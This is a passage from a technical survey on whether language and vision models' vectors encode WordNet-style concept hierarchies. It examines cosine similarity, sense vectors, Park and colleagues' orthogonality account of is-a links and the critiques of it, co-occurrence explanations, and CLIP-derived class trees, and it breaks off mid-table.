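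A definition helps to separate such senses. *Inspicio* (2026), a system for finding word senses in historical languages, represents each Open English Wordnet synset by a short text containing its words, definition, examples and hypernyms, and encodes that text as a vector. It retrieves the 50 synsets whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the vector of a given definition. In preliminary tests, this text worked better than the words or the definition alone.

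### The rule of truth

However a researcher obtains the concept vector c, the rule for an input with activation v usually takes one of two forms:

- the input falls under the concept if cos(v, c) > t, for some threshold t;
- the input falls under the concept if cos(v, c) is higher than the cosine of v with any rival concept's vector.

A linear classifier uses nearly the same rule. It outputs "yes" when w · v + b > 0, where b is a learned constant, which is equivalent to cos(v, w) > −b / (‖v‖ ‖w‖). If all activations have about the same length, the right-hand side is a fixed threshold.

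Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, connect such classifiers to logic. In a formal language, red(x) is true or false, but nothing in the language determines which things are red. They propose using a classifier to decide this and return a probability, and note that a CAV is such a classifier. Either rule above similarly turns an ontology's concept into a predicate that one can check against an activation.

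The two rules suit different concepts. A threshold allows an input to fall under several concepts or none. Choosing the concept with the highest cosine needs no threshold, which is useful with CLIP, where even a picture and a fitting caption typically have a cosine far below 0.5. But this rule assigns each input to only one concept. If a picture has a higher cosine with "dog" than with "mammal", it does not count as showing a mammal, and the axiom "every dog is a mammal" fails. Choosing the highest cosine is therefore safe only for concepts that exclude each other, such as the senses of one word, since an occurrence of "dog" normally means either the animal or the frankfurter, not both.

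### A vector for every WordNet sense

Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, used the rival rule to ground the whole of WordNet in BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters that Google had released the year before. They started from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked words with their WordNet senses. For each marked word, they ran BERT on the sentence and added up the word's activations in the top four layers, which gave a vector of 1,024 numbers. The vector for a sense s is the average over its n examples:

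v(s) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

SemCor has examples for only 16% of WordNet's 206,949 senses (pairs of a word and a synset). Loureiro and Jorge filled the gaps using WordNet's structure. A sense without examples first gets the average vector of the other senses in its synset, so "domestic dog" can get its vector from "dog". If the synset has no vectors, the sense gets the average vector of the synsets that share its hypernym, so a dog breed that never occurs in SemCor gets the average of the breeds that do. The remaining senses get the average vector for their broad category, such as animals, of which WordNet has 45.

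The method identifies the sense of a new word by comparing its activation with the vector of each sense that WordNet lists for that word and choosing the sense with the highest cosine similarity. It was tested on 7,253 words from five standard test sets. The score is F1, which combines the share of answers that are right with the share of all words answered correctly.

| Source of the vectors | Senses covered | F1 |
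|---|---|---|
| labelled examples | 16% | 68.9 |
| + other senses in the synset | 27% | 70.0 |
| + synsets with the same hypernym | 75% | 73.0 |
| + broad category | 100% | 73.8 |

Loureiro and Jorge also ran WordNet's definitions through BERT and attached the resulting vectors to the first ones, which raised the score to 75.4. The best earlier system scored 70.8, and always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 64.8.

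The result grounds WordNet less well than its full coverage suggests. The last step in the table supplied vectors for about 52,000 senses, but with 45 categories it can produce at most 45 different vectors. Thousands of senses are therefore indistinguishable until their definitions are added. This does little harm in the test, where a sense competes only with other senses of the same word, but it would matter for telling two rare dog breeds apart. The filled-in vectors also get their positions from WordNet's links, so they are not evidence that BERT had learned those links.

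The score also depends heavily on which senses are candidates. When Loureiro and Jorge compared each word with all of WordNet's senses, the score fell from 73.8 to 42.7, and with the definitions attached it was only 35.1. It recovered to 66.0 when they added vectors that reflect a word's spelling. In a sentence about Marlon Brando playing Corleone in *The Godfather*, the nearest senses to "Corleone" were a crime syndicate, the mafia and, in third place, a person. In a sentence about Serena Williams at Wimbledon, the nearest sense to "Williams" was professional tennis. BERT's activations clearly contain relevant knowledge, but cosine similarity ranked things associated with the person above the kind of thing the person is.

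Later systems have surpassed these scores. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) extended the method to 14 models and found that the final layer was never the best for reading senses. Its vectors still scored about 75, while ARES, which averages many more examples, reached 77.9 and ConSeC, a network trained specifically for the task, reached 82.0. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes Glite LENS, which scored 83.6 with a method close to the original. Glite LENS computes a vector for every sense in advance and compares it with the word's vector by a dot product. Its developers trained both sets of vectors for this purpose, so the score does not show how an ordinary language model arranges senses.

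Philippov and colleagues also gave large language models the sentence and a numbered list of senses to choose from. On a set of 4,861 words, GPT-5.5 agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time and with corrected labels 95.6% of the time. The model can evidently tell WordNet's senses apart, but we can't tell from its multiple-choice answers which activations it used. There is also a limit to how fine a grounding should be. On 363 disputed words, three professional lexicographers unanimously chose the same sense only 35.5% of the time. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, agreement rose to 63.1%. Many of WordNet's finer distinctions may therefore have no stable counterpart for a vector to match.

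### Why similarity cannot state a taxonomy

So far, cosine has compared an input with a concept. It is tempting to compare two concept vectors in the same way and to read a high cosine as an is-a link. Suppose that three concept vectors a, b and c lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and that two concepts match if their cosine exceeds 0.7:

- cos(a, b) = cos 40° = 0.77, a match;
- cos(b, c) = cos 40° = 0.77, a match;
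- cos(a, c) = cos 80° = 0.17, no match.

Is-a is transitive, so if dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, dogs are animals, but a cosine threshold doesn't preserve this property because small angles can add up to a large one. WordNet has seven links from dog to animal. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, so guaranteeing that similarity between dog and animal would limit each link to about 6.5 degrees, or a cosine of about 0.994. Hardly any concepts except synonyms would meet that threshold.

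Ambiguous words are one source of such chains. A single vector for "mouse" has to lie near both "rodent" and "keyboard", which are not alike. Loureiro and colleagues mention this conflict as a reason for giving each sense its own vector. Separate sense vectors solve the problem for "mouse", but the two ends of a long chain of is-a links can be just as dissimilar even when no word in it is ambiguous.

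The more basic obstacle is that cosine similarity is symmetric and is-a is not. Restoring transitivity by also matching any two concepts connected by a chain of matches makes this worse. The result is an equivalence relation, since it is still symmetric and every concept matches itself, and an equivalence relation can only sort concepts into groups of equals. If dog, cat, mammal and animal end up in one group, the rule treats them as synonyms.

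A high cosine can also reflect a relation other than is-a. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their cosine with a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. Pinstripes are associated with CEOs because executives wear pinstriped suits, but they are not a kind of CEO. Parts, opposites and things that occur together can have similar vectors, and raising the threshold doesn't reliably filter them out.

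Cosine may still work as a test of whether an input shows a dog, but the order of the concepts has to come from something else, such as a separate threshold for each concept. Suppose an activation counts as a dog if it is within 30 degrees of the "dog" vector and as a mammal if it is within 60 degrees of the "mammal" vector, and the two vectors are 25 degrees apart. Anything that counts as a dog is then at most 55 degrees from "mammal", so it also counts as a mammal. If the thresholds are swapped, everything that counts as a mammal also counts as a dog, although the cosine between the two vectors is unchanged. The thresholds turn each concept into a region, and the is-a link depends on which region contains the other.

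### Coordinates and shared directions

Even as a measure of similarity, cosine depends on the scale of the coordinates, which can be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of the user's vector and the film's vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every film and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. For example, a user at (3, 2) moves to (1, 2), and the dot products with the two films are still 5 and 1. But the films are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8.

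Stretching the space changes the cosine, although rotating it does not. Steck and colleagues show that one common training objective places no constraint on the stretching. In an extreme case, one permitted stretching gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. A second common objective fixes the scale by penalizing large user vectors and large item vectors separately, but whether that scale is the best one for measuring similarity remains an open question.

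Steck and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, although they expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one. The last step of a language model is also a dot product, so stretching the unembedding vectors along some directions and shrinking the final activations to match changes the cosines but not the output. The causal inner product is an attempt to choose the coordinates on principle. As more general remedies, Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosine similarity, standardizing the data before training, or computing the cosine in the space of the original data.

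A large component shared by all vectors also distorts cosine similarity. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences in GPT-2, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept practically everything.

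Parupudi studied 19 models that turn text into vectors, with up to 7 billion parameters, and tested how well the cosine between two sentences' vectors matched labels of the sentences' similarity. In nine of the models, mostly plain language models, the vectors varied mainly along a few directions. Removing the top ten directions raised the average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, whereas removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, which were mostly trained for comparison by cosine, removing the top directions lowered the correlation slightly, by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information. Measuring how unevenly a model's vectors spread is therefore useful before correcting them. Another option for uneven models is to compare the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values, which raised the correlation by 0.053.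 Like cosine, this measure is symmetric, so it is no better at expressing is-a.

Word frequency also biases cosine similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT vectors underestimate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments. A single threshold for all of WordNet would therefore be stricter for frequent words such as "dog" than for rarer ones such as "pug".

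When a cosine looks suspicious, it can help to split it into the contributions of individual axes. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, first transform the vectors to make the axes interpretable, so the contributions show which shared meanings account for the total. One could then check, for instance, whether "dog" and "bone" are similar because of an axis for animals or one for food.

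### Similarity in current models

Studies from 2026 confirm that angles between concepts are meaningful in newer language models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, made vectors for 360 words in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models by averaging the activations from four short prompts about each word. They made 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposites. The positions of the words along these axes correlated with ratings from an American survey, at more than 0.8 for the best axes and a little over 0.3 for the worst. The cosines between the axes closely tracked the correlations between the survey scales, so if people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the directions for beautiful and soft lie close together in the model.

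When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activation along one axis, the model's judgments of the word on other axes also shifted, in proportion to the cosine between the axes. Moving "piano" toward "beautiful", for example, can also shift the model's judgment of it toward "soft". This is causal evidence that cosine measures a real association in the model. An ontology should not derive one property from the other, however, because being beautiful does not entail being soft.

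A removal test also supports using averages. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) measured how often cosine similarity could identify a sentence's paraphrase. It reports that subtracting the relevant averaged meaning vectors made paraphrases much harder to find, while subtracting shuffled ones had almost no effect.

However, an average discards the effect of context, which differs from concept to concept. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how far and in which direction the activations of about 1,000 words moved between a neutral prompt and five prompts that emphasized, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. In the 23 models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the most important direction explained only 7% to 15% of the movement. One direction would explain nearly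 all of it if context added the same vector to every concept.

Words for concrete things moved in more uniform directions than words for abstract ones, though the correlation was modest. The movements were also similar enough across models that Hu and colleagues could predict one model's movements from another's better than a baseline did. A grounding's vector and threshold, if calibrated in one kind of sentence, may therefore not work in another, and the problem is probably worse for abstract concepts such as "justice" than for concrete ones such as "dog".

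## The is-a relation as vector arithmetic

Unlike cosine similarity, subtraction depends on order, so dog − mammal and mammal − dog are opposite vectors. Because the is-a relation also has a direction, researchers have looked for it in the differences between vectors, an idea that goes back to word analogies.

### Analogies and fixed offsets

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who developed the word2vec method of learning word vectors from text, found that such vectors could complete analogies by addition and subtraction. The best-known example is "man is to woman as king is to queen":

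king − man + woman ≈ queen

A program computes "king" − "man" + "woman" and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If it picks "queen", the step from "man" to "woman" seems to be the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and a single vector, the offset, can represent the whole relation.

Analogies are a weaker test of this than they seem. Programs usually exclude the three input words from the search. When the offset from "man" to "woman" is short, king − man + woman stays closest to "king", and the program returns "queen" only because "king" is excluded. A correct answer then shows that "queen" is near "king", but not that the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen". It can also be unclear which relation a pair illustrates, since a king and a queen are also chess pieces. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation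 Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes this point about word pairs in general and adds that a concept such as truthfulness has no specific pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the Golden Gate Bridge as another concept that pairs don't naturally cover.

No fixed offset can lead from every word to its hypernym. If adding one vector r did so, dog + r and cat + r would both equal mammal, so dog and cat would have the same vector. In 2014, Ruiji Fu and colleagues concluded from Chinese word vectors that the is-a relation was too complicated for a single offset. They instead learned a matrix that turns a word's vector into an approximation of its hypernym's. A matrix can map different vectors to the same one. For example, if dog is (2, 1), cat is (2, −1) and mammal is (2, 0), a matrix that sets the second coordinate to zero maps both dog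 and cat to mammal.

One matrix is still not enough for a whole taxonomy. In this example mammal is the midpoint of dog and cat, so any matrix that sends both of them to mammal also sends mammal to itself instead of to animal. Fu and colleagues grouped the word pairs by their offsets and learned a separate matrix for each group, which gave an F-score of 73.74% on a hand-labelled test set of 418 entities and their hypernyms. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies hierarchies in the middle layers of language models. But fitting a matrix to known is-a pairs reveals little about how the vectors are arranged.

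### Choosing the coordinates

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement that needs no learned matrix. It derives this arrangement from how adding a concept's vector to the final activation should change a language model's output.

The model scores each token y by the dot product of the final activation v with the token's unembedding vector u(y), and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. For any two tokens, therefore,

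ln [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = v · (u(y₁) − u(y₀))

Adding a vector c to v changes these log-odds by c · (u(y₁) − u(y₀)), whatever the text was. A vector for "male → female" should have a positive dot product with queen − king, and a dot product of zero with roi − king because changing the sex should not change the language from English to French. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same, as sex and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

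The causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. It uses the freedom to stretch a model's coordinates without changing its output. Three of the four researchers had shown in 2024 that, under such an inner product, the vector to add to an activation to change a concept is the same as the difference between two unembedding vectors. A talk by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) on the same work gives the example of "male → female". The direction is queen − king among unembedding vectors and "She is the" minus "He is the" among activations, and these are the same vector in the stretched coordinates.

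Nobody can list every pair of separable concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate the coordinates by whitening:

g(y) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u(y) − mean of u)

Whitening centers the token vectors at the origin and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. In whitened coordinates, two concept vectors are perpendicular exactly when their token scores are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The estimate therefore equates concepts being free to vary with their scores being uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

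There is little independent support for whitening. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether it helps transfer a concept vector from one language to another. Across 68 combinations of a model and a language pair, whitening beat the plain method 50.3% of the time, and a control that rescaled by the same amounts along random directions beat it 51.0% of the time. They tested transfer between languages rather than is-a links, for which Park and colleagues do report that whitening makes a difference.

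### A parent and its refinements

Unlike "male", "animal" has no natural opposite, so Park and colleagues represent it by the set of all tokens that name animals. They say one concept is subordinate to another, the is-a relation, if its set lies inside the other's. Adding the "animal" vector should then make animal words more likely as a group without changing the relative odds of any two of them.

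The rest follows from the formula for log-odds. The odds between "dog" and "cat" change by animal · (g(dog) − g(cat)). This has to be zero, so "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, as do all other animal words. By the same reasoning, all remaining words share a single lower value. With a suitable choice of origin,

animal · g(y) = b if y names an animal, and 0 if it does not

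A direction has no length, so Park and colleagues use the constant b to set one. They give the "animal" vector a squared length of b, so that dividing the dot product by b gives 1 for animal words and 0 for the others. They allow for some scatter around these two values in a trained model.

Now take the difference mammal − animal. Its dot product is zero for words that don't name animals, one constant for mammals and a lower constant for other animals. The difference therefore separates mammals from other animals and ignores everything else. Adding the "animal" vector must not change the odds between mammals and other animals, which means that

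animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement. For example, let

- animal = (1, 0, 0)
- mammal = (1, 1, 0)
- dog = (1, 1, 1)

The refinements are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each is perpendicular to the vectors above it. The squared lengths are 1, 2 and 3. Four possible word vectors then give the following scores, each of which is a dot product divided by the concept's squared length:

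| Word | g(y) | animal | mammal | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "poodle" | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "cat" | (1, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "sparrow" | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "table" | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores work as truth values, and every word that counts as a mammal also counts as an animal. Unlike cosine, the arithmetic also depends on the order of the two concepts. The cosine between animal and mammal is 0.71 in either order, but animal · (mammal − animal) is 0, while mammal · (animal − mammal) is −1.

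However, the derivation shows only that is-a implies perpendicularity, not the converse. For example, the vector (1, 0, 5) passes the test for a kind of animal because its first coordinate is 1, but it could stand for furniture. A program could use the test to reject a proposed is-a link but would need other evidence to accept one.

In the same account, the concepts mammal, bird and fish are the corners of a triangle, and larger groups of alternatives form polytopes, which generalize polygons to higher dimensions. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more probable would also change the odds between mammal and bird. All three vectors contain the "animal" vector, so the triangle is perpendicular to it. Finer categories, such as elephant, tiger and dog, form another triangle in further perpendicular directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language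 Models* (2026) starts from the same coordinates but treats concepts as regions.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the account on Gemma-2B, a Google model with a 256,000-token vocabulary and 2,048-dimensional representations, and on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. For each synset, they collected the words of all the synsets below it, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 of these words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. The word sets don't distinguish between senses, so "dog" counts as both an animal and a food, because it can also mean a frankfurter.

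The simplest estimate of a concept vector is the average of its words' whitened vectors. Park and colleagues found that scores on this average scattered widely, so they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis. It looks for a direction d along which the concept's words have a high average m but differ little from one another:

d = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖, and the concept vector is (d · m) d

C is the covariance of the concept's words. A few dozen words can't determine a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, so the researchers used a standard correction, called shrinkage, and a generalized inverse.

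They first checked whether the vectors work for new words. They estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and computed the scores of the other 30%, which should be 1. For most noun synsets, these held-out words averaged close to 1, while random words scored close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors so that each word received another word's vector. The held-out words then also scored close to 0, so the result depends on what the words mean.

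The next prediction was that the difference child − parent is perpendicular to the parent's vector, so the cosine between them should be 0. Across the noun hierarchy it was close to 0, but it was far below 0 when a random concept replaced the parent. Without whitening, the cosines for true parents also moved away from 0. The results were much the same for verbs and for LLaMA-3.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a vector to the final activation. Adding the plant → animal vector raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words change by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across word pairs is 1.22, a factor of 3.4 in the odds, so many individual pairs shift considerably in opposite directions. The vectors were estimated from all the words, including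 those used to measure the effect, so the large change in the target concept is partly a result of the method.

### Nonsense categories and the authors' reply

The first version of the paper had fewer controls. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran its code on two new sets of words. One contained emotions, such as joy and sadness, with lists of related words. The other contained five meaningless categories; the first included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals. The vectors also seemed perpendicular, and the meaningless categories formed the same kind of polytope. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, expanded the post and found the same geometry even in random, untrained unembedding vectors.

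They give two mathematical reasons. First, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of around 1/√2048 = 0.02 in Gemma's case. Second, whitening brings the token vectors even closer to perpendicular, and if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make them all exactly perpendicular. Any hierarchy would then pass the test. Their example uses a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and only a is a "lant".

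Golechha and colleagues' example contains an error that does not affect the conclusion. They define blegg as the sum a + b + c, which makes blegg · (lant − blegg) equal to 1 − 3 = −2, not 0 as they state. However, Park and colleagues' vectors behave like averages instead of sums. With blegg = (a + b + c)/3, the dot product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the invented hierarchy does pass the orthogonality test.

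In a reply under the post, Park pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness did not include an estimated "joy" vector. When Park computed one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with "sadness" was 0.22, so the two vectors are neither perpendicular nor opposite. The account predicts a moderate positive cosine for siblings because they share their parent's vector. The result still counts against steering a model from sadness to joy by reversing a vector, and the critics kept this concern after an email exchange with Park and colleagues.

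Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the next version of the paper added random parents and shuffled vectors. The random-parent baseline addresses the simplest form of the objection. If a parent w and a child z are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between w and z − w is −1/√2, or about −0.71, rather than 0, so near-perpendicularity in high dimensions makes the test fail.

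The shuffled vectors also passed at first, which made the result less reassuring. Park and colleagues attribute this to inclusion, since the words of "mammal" are all among the words of "animal", which is enough to make the refinement perpendicular even when the words are random. They then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors fell to roughly −0.2.

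This control is easier to understand with plain averages, which behave similarly to the discriminant estimate. With averages, animal · mammal is the mean dot product of mammal words with the "animal" vector, and the squared length of "animal" is the mean dot product of all animal words with it. The refinement is therefore perpendicular to "animal" if mammal words score as high on that vector, on average, as animal words in general. When every mammal word was used to compute the "animal" vector, a random list of words passes too, because each word raises its own score by the same amount.

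When the two vectors were estimated from separate samples, about 30% of the words used for the "mammal" vector were not used for the "animal" vector. If the vectors are random, these words score about 0 on "animal", which lowers the average by 30%. The expected cosine is then −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.14 when it has five times as many, which fits the drop that Park and colleagues observed. In the real model, mammal words left out of the "animal" vector score nearly as high on it as those included, so the cosine hardly changes.

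The orthogonality result thus depends on the same fact as the check on unseen words, that a vector made from some of a category's words also works for the rest. This is evidence that Gemma's unembedding vectors group words by WordNet category, and neither whitening nor high dimensionality explains it. But the result is less specific to the is-a relation than the theory suggests, because a topic and a subtopic, such as sport and tennis, would presumably pass the same test if their words had enough in common.

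The critics have the better case on polytopes. Any three vectors that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a simplex, the equivalent shape for more points. Park answers that the words of each category should also cluster at its corner, but concedes that they are somewhat dispersed. One reader who repeated the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got the shapes, although the random groups lay closer to the center than the animals did. Distance from the center might therefore be a better measure of a meaningful category than the shape.

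### Co-occurrence and the tree

Even if the grouping is real, it might come from something simpler than a representation of is-a. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that it comes from which words appear near each other in text. They measure this for words i and j by

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

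P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be by chance. M is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance and 1 if they occur together three times as often.

Nava and Wyart computed M from the English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving more weight to closer ones. They removed ambiguous cases and kept 11,735 words, each matched to one WordNet synset. The average of M fell with distance in the WordNet hierarchy, approximately as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links between the words. This formula gives 0.57 for one link, 0.17 for two and 0.01 for four.

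A small example shows how a tree emerges from such numbers. Bird and fish are both animals, and flower and tree are both plants, so each pair is two links apart, and any animal is four links from any plant. With a for a word with itself, b for siblings and c for cousins, the table of M values is:

| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | a | b | c | c |
| fish | b | a | c | c |
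| flower | c | c | a | b |
| tree | c | c | b | a |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of four numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. The matrix has these:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue a + b + 2c = 2.16;
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue a + b − 2c = 2.11;
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both with eigenvalue a − b = 1.80.

The first eigenvector gives all four words the same weight. The second separates animals from plants, and the last two separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The coarse split comes before the fine ones whenever siblings occur together more often than cousins (b > c). Nava and Wyart prove a general version for regular trees in which M decreases with distance. In these trees, the eigenvectors follow the branches, and the main splits appear in order from broadest to narrowest.

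This matters for word vectors because word2vec approximately builds its vectors from the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The main axes of the vectors should therefore be splits of the taxonomy. Nava and Wyart tested this on 15-word trees from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting concepts. In word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma's unembedding vectors, the leading axes matched the predicted ones much better than they did with shuffled words. The match also held without whitening, so whitening can't be its cause.

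Finally, they ran Park and colleagues' test on vectors that did not come from a language model. They applied the fitted formula for M to the distances in WordNet and made vectors from the result. With separate 70% samples for each concept, the refinements were again nearly perpendicular to their parents, and random parents again gave cosines far from 0. Scores for unseen words also behaved as they do in Gemma, though with more scatter. Even without noise, the refinements were not exactly perpendicular, so co-occurrence does not predict exact perpendicularity.

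The experiment shows that the pattern can arise without any mechanism devoted to hierarchy, but not quite that co-occurrence in real text is enough to produce it. Nava and Wyart computed the artificial vectors from WordNet distances and left out the fluctuations around the average, so the vectors contain the WordNet tree by construction. The same test on vectors computed from the actual Wikipedia counts would be more convincing.

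Co-occurrence is also symmetric, so the entry for (dog, mammal) is the same as the entry for (mammal, dog). Park and colleagues' method gets the direction of the is-a link largely from the word sets that WordNet supplies. Without already knowing which words count as mammals and which as animals, a researcher could not compute the two vectors or tell which concept is the parent.

### What is left of the functional reading

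In Park and colleagues' interpretation, refinements are perpendicular to their parents so that one concept can change without disturbing another. Nava and Wyart reply that the arrangement may help with this, but that this is not why it exists. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model can use a structure that it acquired for other reasons.

At the model's last step, the functional reading is true almost by definition. If the unembedding vectors have the right geometry, adding the "animal" vector must raise the logits of animal words by roughly the same amount. Park and colleagues' intervention is a calculation of this kind. It does not show that earlier layers produce an "animal" vector when a text is about a dog, or that the model gets from "dog" to "animal" by dropping refinements. Park and colleagues say that their technique works only for the final layer and that the geometry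 of the internal layers is an open question.

Three later results suggest that the tree structure in unembedding vectors does not carry over easily to activations. Nava and Wyart found the tree in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model, but the match was much weaker than for unembedding vectors. They used single words as prompts and did not search for the best layer, so a better setup might produce a stronger match.

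Acharya and colleagues found that differences between unembedding vectors, such as queen − king, lie mainly in directions along which the vocabulary varies a lot. Concept vectors computed from the final layer's activations instead lie mainly in directions along which it varies little, and this held in all 17 of their models. In Gemma and Llama models, adding a concept vector along these low-variance directions also disrupted the text less. A vector estimated from a list of words may therefore be a poor substitute for one estimated from activations.

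The most direct test, in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), gave the worst result. It applied Park and colleagues' approach to activations for texts about mathematical structures, using two Qwen-based models and 120 pairs of a concept and its ancestor. The cosine between the parent and the refinement should have been 0, but it was between −0.67 and −0.68, compared with −0.70 when a random concept replaced the parent. By this measure, the activations for a concept and its parent were hardly more related than those for two random concepts. However, mathematical structures may be unusual, and texts are not the same as lists of words.

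## The network's own hierarchy compared with the ontology's

Park and colleagues started from WordNet's categories and checked whether a model's vectors fit them. This kind of test can't find groupings that WordNet lacks, such as animals that people usually photograph indoors. Other methods first build a hierarchy from the network, without using the ontology's is-a links, and then compare it with the ontology's.

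### Clustering CLIP's class names

Keser and colleagues do this for CLIP, OpenAI's pair of image and text networks. They run each class name through the text network, usually in the form "a photo of a dog", to get one vector per class. They then treat each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree with the classes as its leaves, and each cluster becomes a superclass whose vector is the mean of its members' vectors.

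The last step is to name the superclasses. For every class in a cluster, the program collects the terms that ConceptNet links to it through five relations (IsA, HasA, PartOf, HasProperty and MadeOf). It runs these terms through the text network and picks the one whose vector is closest to the cluster's mean. A superclass can therefore get the name of a part, a material or a typical setting. Keser and colleagues deliberately included this range of relations because a network may group cats with dogs as indoor things rather than as mammals. But a cat is not a kind of "indoor", so the result is only partly a taxonomy in WordNet's sense.

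The method rests on four assumptions:

- the vector for a text is close to the vectors for matching images;
- every class has a good vector in the first place;
- subclasses lie evenly around their parent, so that their mean is a fair estimate of it;
- a point between two concept vectors also stands for some concept.

Keser and colleagues say the third assumption does not hold in general, though it has been a workable simplification. One problem is that the mean depends on which subclasses are listed. Their test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, six of which are animals: bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. Four of the six are mammals, so an "animal" vector averaged from all six leans toward mammals, regardless of CLIP's own vector for the word. The first assumption is also doubtful, since their plots show texts and images in separate regions of CLIP's space.

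To test a tree, Keser and colleagues used it to classify CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A program starts at the top and moves to whichever child has the highest cosine similarity to the image, until it reaches a leaf. If no child is similar enough, it can stop early and give a general answer such as "some animal". They compared this method with CLIP's usual procedure of choosing the best leaf directly.

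The tree can lose accuracy even when every leaf is in a sensible place. Suppose four classes lie on a line at 0, 3, 7 and 13. Clustering joins the first two, with a mean of 1.5, and the last two, with a mean of 10. An image at 5.5 is closest to the class at 7, but it is 4 from the first mean and 4.5 from the second, so the tree sends it down the wrong branch. Errors of this kind send images from wide clusters to compact ones.

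The loss was small in practice. The table gives the results for three versions of CLIP, from weakest to strongest. Its last two columns are from a separate experiment that added superclasses from an outside ontology to the prompts.

| CLIP version | No tree | Extracted tree | WordNet names in the prompt | GPT-4 names in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69% | 67% | 31% | 36% |
| ViT-B/32 | 89% | 85% | 40% | 53% |
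| ViT-L/14 | 95% | 92% | 52% | 54% |

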